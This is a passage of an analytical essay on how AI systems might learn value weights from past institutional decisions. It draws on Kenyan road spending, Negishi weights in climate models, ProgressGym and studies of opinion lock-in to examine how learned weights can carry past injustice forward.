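A developer who wanted a single number might choose 2.75, the middle of the wider range. The system would then accept the second plan and reject the third, and nobody would know that the council's record supported neither decision. A system that kept the whole range could refer both plans to the council. It could add that the decision on the second plan depends on what the council had expected from plan B, which someone may be able to look up.

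Ranges can widen quickly when several assumptions are in doubt. Uncertainty about the elasticity alone left the weight on the richest Americans anywhere between 0.56 and 0.87. Letting χ also vary from −0.10 to 0.10 widens the range to about 0.45 to 0.90. Analysts can make the range as wide or narrow as they like by choosing which explanations to call credible, and a critic could fairly say that it leaves too much undecided. A single estimate depends on the same choice, but publishing a range with its assumptions lets other people dispute that choice. Sometimes no weights fit any credible explanation, as with the judges who failed Rambachan's test. The analyst should then report that result instead of the closest fit, because using the closest weights would build the institution's mistakes into the values an AI system follows.

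## Whether past injustice can be kept out of the learned weights

Even if an analyst recovered an institution's weights exactly, an AI system that copied them would treat people unjustly wherever the institution had. Researchers can seldom measure how unjust an institution's record is, but they were able to do so in Kenya.

### Roads for the president's districts

Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Democracy*, traced road spending in Kenya's 41 districts from independence in 1963 to 2011. One ethnic group made up most of the population in 38 districts, and the president's office kept close control of road building. Overall, districts where most people shared the president's ethnicity received about twice the national average per head. In the autocratic years, from 1970 to 1992, they received almost three times the average. In years when the constitution allowed opposition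 parties, the estimate falls to about 1.4 times, which is not statistically distinguishable from equal treatment.

Economic potential doesn't explain the gap. Burgess and colleagues simulated a road network that first connected the towns with the most people and the least distance between them, and presidents' districts had no significant advantage. Old Michelin maps, which don't depend on government accounts, show an even larger bias in where paved roads appeared. The maps provide weaker evidence that democracy ended the bias, because the estimated gap in democratic years is still sizeable but very imprecise.

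To turn spending into weights, suppose that people's benefit from roads rises with the logarithm of spending per head. An extra shilling then adds w/s of weighted benefit in a district with weight w and spending per head s. The inverse-optimum method treats the existing budget as the best one, so w/s must be the same everywhere, which makes the weights proportional to spending per head. Kalenjin districts received about half the national average before 1978, when Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, became president. Afterwards they received close to three times the average. A system trained on the earlier years would therefore give a Kalenjin resident about half the average person's weight, and one trained on the later years would give close to three times.

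The table shows how much more the two presidential groups' districts received than all other districts, in multiples of average national spending per head.

| Years | President | Regime | Kikuyu districts | Kalenjin districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–1969 | Kenyatta (Kikuyu) | Democracy | −0.44 | −0.57 |
| 1970–1978 | Kenyatta (Kikuyu) | Autocracy | 0.96 | −0.17 |
| 1979–1992 | Moi (Kalenjin) | Autocracy | 0.66 | 1.88 |
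| 1993–2002 | Moi (Kalenjin) | Democracy | −0.88 | 0.70 |
| 2003–2011 | Kibaki (Kikuyu) | Democracy | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Only 0.96 and 1.88 are statistically distinguishable from zero. Averaged over all 49 years, Kalenjin districts are 0.46 ahead of the others and Kikuyu districts 0.12 ahead. The Kalenjin average is higher mainly because Moi's autocracy lasted fourteen years and Kenyatta's nine, but an analyst who fitted one set of weights to the whole record might conclude that Kenya valued the Kalenjin most. If the analyst also gave the system data on which group each president came from, it would learn to favour the president's group, a rule that is more accurate but no more attractive.

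The spending figures don't show which years are the right ones to learn from. In 1992, an analyst who preferred recent data would have picked the most unequal period. Learning from the democratic years gives nearly equal weights, but an analyst who picks those years does so because of a prior belief about how governments ought to treat people.

The weights may reflect a president's need for political support rather than affection for the favoured group. Burgess and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a president cares only about the money he can take. He taxes everyone heavily and spends some of the proceeds on his own group, because he needs its support to stay in office. Weak institutions let him neglect everyone else. A system that copied the weights would keep favouring his group after he had left office, when the political reason for doing so was gone.

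### How copying widens old gaps

Roads last for decades, so the effects of bias in building them outlast the government responsible. Burgess and colleagues found that districts outside the two presidential groups never received full compensation for the roads they had missed under autocracy. Equal spending from 1993 would have left the old gap in place, and a system that kept applying the old weights would have widened it every year.

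Old favouritism can also affect a system that gives everyone the same weight. Suppose 2,000 vehicles a day use a paved road in a favoured district and 300 use a dirt track in a neglected one. Resurfacing the road would save each driver one minute, and paving the track would save each driver five. If the projects cost the same, a system that counted everyone's minutes equally would resurface the road, because that saves 2,000 minutes a day rather than 1,500. But the road carries more traffic partly because an earlier government built it there, and the system treats this result of past bias as ordinary demand.

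### Climate models that take today's incomes as optimal

Some climate economists have chosen weights that make the existing distribution of income count as the best one. Their models divide the world into regions and calculate which path of emissions cuts would maximise total wellbeing. In these models an extra dollar adds more to a poor person's wellbeing than to a rich person's, so if transfers between regions were allowed, the best result would come from moving money from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal. The modellers wanted advice about carbon, so they looked for weights that would prevent this.

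With α for a person's weight, x for their consumption and u′(x) for the wellbeing that one more dollar would bring them, moving a dollar from a rich person to a poor one changes total weighted wellbeing by

α(poor)·u′(x poor) − α(rich)·u′(x rich)

If the present distribution is optimal, this must be zero for any two people, so each person's weight must be

α = 1/u′(x)

or some fixed multiple of it. Economists call these Negishi weights, after Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that a competitive market maximises a sum of utilities weighted in this way. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes the result and comments that it gives the greatest weight to the desires of those with the least need. The derivation is the inverse-optimum method again, with the world's income distribution in place of a tax schedule. A legislature at least votes on a tax schedule, but no institution ever chose the world's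 income distribution.

If wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption, u′(x) is 1/x and the weight is x. Someone who consumes $50,000 a year then has ten times the weight of someone who consumes $5,000. Suppose a climate policy would cost the richer person $100 and spare the poorer one $50 of damage.

| Weights | Richer person's loss | Poorer person's gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100/50,000 = 0.002 | 50/5,000 = 0.010 | Adopt |
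| Negishi (10 to 1) | 10 × 0.002 = 0.020 | 0.010 | Reject |

Suppose the poorer person consumes only $2,500 because someone once seized half of the family's land. With equal weights, the same $50 would count twice as much, because the person needs it more. But the seizure also halves the Negishi weight on the victim's wellbeing, which cancels the increase exactly, so the model ranks policies as it did before.

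Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, objects that such models treat human welfare as more valuable in richer regions. She also finds the models inconsistent. When they compare generations, they assume that an extra dollar does less for richer people, which is one reason they discount the gains of a wealthier future, but they suppress this assumption when they compare regions. Finally, she complains that hardly anyone who uses the results knows about the weights, because modellers describe them in technical terms, such as equalising the shadow price of capital.

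The modellers have a reasonable but limited defence. One group, whom Stanton quotes, wrote that without the weights, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". William Nordhaus, who developed the best-known of these models, has said that if the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic". On this view, the weights are used to calculate what markets would do if prices reflected climate damage, and nobody should read them as a judgement about people. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, accepts the distinction but points out that anyone who draws policy advice from such a model needs a moral argument for its weights. An AI system that learned from the models' recommendations would not learn that the weights behind them were never meant as moral judgements.

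Negishi weights remain common, and Lang lists four well-known models that use them (RICE, MERGE, REMIND and WITCH). Using a version of RICE, he compared Negishi weights with equal weights on everyone's wellbeing, ruling out transfers between countries in both cases. If the whole world must have one carbon price, equal weights raise the 2025 price by about 15 per cent. If rich countries may have higher prices than poor ones, equal weights reduce total emissions by 21 per cent. The single price rises mainly because of Africa, which has the lowest income, the fastest population growth and the most to lose from warming. Africa would prefer a price more than twice the one that Negishi weights produce.

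A 15 per cent change is modest, considering how much the weights differ. Equal weights give more importance to the climate damage poor people suffer, but also to what they pay to cut emissions, and the two effects partly offset each other. Lang proves that in principle the price could move in either direction. So unjust weights don't always lead to very different decisions, and the only way to find out whether they do is to run the model with other weights.

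### People and animals the record leaves out

Negishi weights at least give poor people some weight. Other interests may never have entered a decision at all. Suppose the city council's plan A for a clinic would also have polluted a river and cost a camp of migrant workers, group Z, five units of wellbeing. The council still chose plan A, worth 3 units to X, over plan B, worth 1 to X and 4 to Y. If it knew about the pollution, its choice implies

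3·wX − 5·wZ > wX + 4·wY

If wX is 3 and wY is 1, then wZ must be below 0.4. The choice sets no lower limit, so wZ could as easily be 0 as 0.39. If the council didn't know about the pollution, we can't infer anything about wZ from its choice. If the analyst doesn't know about it either, the equation will have no term for Z and the system will learn no weight for it. In practice, the system would then ignore harm to the camp.

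A learned weight of zero can therefore mean that an institution considered some people and dismissed them, or that it never thought of them. More decisions of the same kind can't show which, because each leaves out the same people. Those who couldn't vote are the obvious example, but people who could vote may be left out too. At independence, 70 per cent of Kenyans belonged to neither the Kikuyu nor the Kalenjin, and road spending in their districts was below the national average in each of the 23 years of autocracy.

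Economists often infer how much weight to give people not yet born from choices that living people make for themselves. The discount rate in many climate models includes a rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight on later people merely because they live later. At 1.5 per cent a year, someone alive a century from now has 23 per cent of the weight of someone alive today, and a rate of 3 per cent reduces that to 5 per cent. Savings and interest rates show how impatient people are about their own spending. Stanton argues that this impatience is quite different from a decision about how much one generation should count to another, and that no economic theory or scientific fact settles that decision.

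An analyst may mistake a figure in an institution's records for the value the institution places on an animal's interests. Suppose a road agency's cost-benefit analyses price collisions with deer by the cost of repairing the cars. Its decisions about fencing would then imply a value for each collision avoided, but that value would include nothing for the deer. Similarly, the price of a pig reflects what it is worth to a farmer. A law against cruelty is better evidence of concern for animals, but it usually bans certain acts without setting how much an animal's suffering counts against a person's convenience.

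### Imposing equal or minimum weights

The simplest remedy is to override the weights learned from past decisions and give everyone the same weight. The developer must then specify what is counted equally. Negishi weights, for example, count a dollar the same whoever receives it, and so give much more weight to the wellbeing of rich people than to that of poor people.

A milder version sets a minimum. If the learned weights average one, the developer can choose a floor m between 0 and 1 and use

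final weight = m + (1 − m)·(learned weight)

The table applies this to three invented groups of equal size.

| Floor m | Group P | Group Q | Group R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weights as learned) | 2.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1 (equal weights) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a floor of 0.8, P's advantage over R falls from 24 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, and the record determines only a fifth of each weight. A group that the record leaves out would get the floor, but only if someone puts it on the list. The record can't supply m, so the developer has to decide how much influence past decisions should have, which is small at 0.8 and large at 0.2.

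Even with equal weights, the developer needs data on how much each plan would help each group, and these measurements can reflect injustice too, as the kidney formula did. Equal weights also don't repair past harm. No change of weights would have given Black kidney candidates back their lost waiting time. Kenya's neglected districts would have needed more than an equal share for some years, and how much more depends on what the country owed them.

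A developer could also limit an AI system's results instead of its weights. In the model of Burgess and colleagues, institutions prevent a president from spending more per head on any group than θ times the national average. If θ is 1, every group gets the same amount per head, whatever the president prefers. A similar cap on an AI system that allocated road money would protect people even if its weights were badly wrong. The cap is crude, because a thinly populated district may need more road per person. But on this account, Kenya's gap closed because Moi faced tighter limits, not because he had come to care more about other groups.

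### Keeping only decisions that survived a challenge

Another remedy is to learn only from decisions that withstood an election, an appeal or a public inquiry. This would remove overruled precedents, and it uses more of the record than equal weights do. In Kenya, keeping only the years with legal opposition parties would leave 26 of 49, and the weights learned from them would be close to equal. The remedy works there despite the vote fraud and abuse of the state machinery that Burgess and colleagues describe in Moi's victories of 1992 and 1997.

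A decision's survival is evidence that it was fair only if the people it harmed could challenge it. Kenya's most biased road budgets survived for 23 years because the government had banned the opposition. Where challenges are legal but expensive, filtering out overturned decisions could even make the weights worse. Suppose an agency makes 100 unfair decisions against rich residents and 100 against poor ones. If the rich overturn 60 and the poor overturn 10, the filtered record contains 40 unfair decisions against the rich and 90 against the poor. A system trained on that record would learn a bias that the agency didn't have. Animals and future people never bring challenges, so every decision that ignored them stays in the record.

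Someone therefore has to judge which opportunities to challenge a decision were real. That takes less moral theory than choosing the weights directly, since people who disagree about road spending may agree that banning the opposition was unfair. We can then learn a good deal from the record, but only about groups that had a fair chance to object.

### Extrapolating moral change

Past decisions also show values changing, and a system might learn the direction of change instead of the average. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* as a test bed for this idea. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents, and trained a smaller and a larger language model on text from each of the nine centuries. These 18 models stand in for the people of their time. Each answers a long questionnaire about moral dilemmas and worldviews,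 and the researchers condense its answers into 19 numbers.

The test bed has three tasks. A system must follow values as they change from century to century, predict how they will change next, or influence a simulated population without holding it back. The score measures how closely the resulting values match those of the historical models, and in the last two tasks later centuries count for more.

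Qiu and colleagues compared systems that learn from the current century with systems that extrapolate to later ones. If one century's model rejects an answer (−1) and the next century's model accepts it (+1), a straight line through the two points gives +3 for the century after that, and the training data then include the accepted answer three times. A second-order version fits a parabola through three centuries and looks two centuries ahead. This can go badly wrong if people rejected an answer and then accepted it for two centuries running (−1, +1, +1), because the parabola gives −5 and the system would train strongly towards the view that people had abandoned. A society that gave up slavery and never went back could produce this sequence.

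The table gives the scores with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

| What the system learns from | Following (maximum 8) | Predicting (maximum 45) | Influencing (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current century | 7.0 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| A straight-line forecast | 6.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| A parabola | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

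The system that made no forecast scored best on prediction. With ordinary RLHF, the parabola raised the best prediction score from 23.3 to 29.5, but that is still lower than any prediction score in the table. In the third task, RLHF systems that extrapolated stopped following instructions, so they have no score. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They used only the smaller models, nearly all the text is in English, and they acknowledge that the historical models reflect changes in values only to a limited extent. On some basic moral questions, the models of different centuries gave very similar answers, so a system could score well there without anticipating any change.

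A score that rewards closeness to later centuries treats later values as better, although Qiu and colleagues say that they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. Values sometimes get worse. In Kenya, the spending advantage of the president's own group was 0.96 under Kenyatta's autocracy and 1.88 under Moi's. A straight-line forecast from these two periods gives 2.80 for the next one, but the actual figure was 0.70. An analyst needs a standard from outside the trend to know that the 1990s were progress and the 1970s were not. Qiu and colleagues' texts also come mostly from people who could write and publish, so the views of many of those who suffered most are missing.

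History may be more useful as evidence of how moral change happens. An analyst who already believes that excluding people from a vote is wrong could study which arguments and institutions ended earlier exclusions, and look for similar exclusions today. The value audit proposed for PROGRESA uses data in a similar way.

### Systems that learn from their own influence

Once an AI system helps make an institution's decisions, as GRADE did at the University of Texas, those decisions become part of the record used to train later systems. Suppose a council used to count group X twice as much as group Y and now wants to count them equally. A system trained on the old record makes 80 per cent of the council's decisions, councillors make the rest, and every few years the council retrains the system on the latest decisions. If the learned weight is simply the average of the weights behind those decisions,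 the ratio falls from 2 to 1.8 (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) after one round of retraining and to 1.64 after two. After five rounds it is still 1.33, though the councillors have counted both groups equally throughout. If the system makes every decision, the ratio stays at 2. The council could avoid this by labelling the system's decisions and leaving them out of the training data.

People's opinions may go round a similar loop. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study what happens when a chatbot learns from its users while they learn from it. In their model, each person estimates some unknown quantity from their own noisy observations and from the chatbot's answer. They take that answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion and everyone else's, so the group counts the same evidence over and over. With n users, let λ1 be how far the chatbot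 trusts each user and λ2 how far each user trusts the chatbot, where 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

n·λ1·λ2 > 1

For 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to exceed the threshold. In simulations, the group found the truth every time when the product was 0.9 and never when it was 1.1. Larger groups don't automatically exceed the threshold, because people tend to trust each member of a large group less.

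Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people with views on contested topics from an online debating forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority without knowing that it was summarising their own opinions. On all four topics, their views ended up close together near one extreme. This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but the simulated people were following instructions about how much to trust the authority, so real users might not behave the same way.

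Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what real users wrote, across 837,989 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the most active individuals, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two results were statistically significant. Something else may have changed on the same dates, and these models are now old. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early and call for randomised experiments. Less variety isn't always a loss, since people also become more alike when they all give up a prejudice.

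Defenders of learned weights can reply that such loops are a reason to write the weights down. A published list stays the same until somebody changes it, whereas values a language model absorbed from millions of conversations may shift without anyone noticing. People can also dispute a number once they can see it, as they did with the penalties in St George's admissions program. Stanton similarly suggests publishing climate model results with and without the Negishi weights, or using a weight on poorer regions that policymakers can raise or lower.

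This is a good argument for visible weights, though it supports weights chosen by people as much as weights learned from the past. Visibility also isn't enough on its own. The Negishi weights appeared in published descriptions of the models for years, in language that few users understood. Throughout the 1970s and 1980s, Kenyans could see where the new roads went, but the bias faded only after opposition parties, a freer press and a more active parliament made it harder for the president to ignore complaints. Future people and animals can't complain at all, so an institution that wanted its weights to be open to challenge would have to appoint somebody to object for them.
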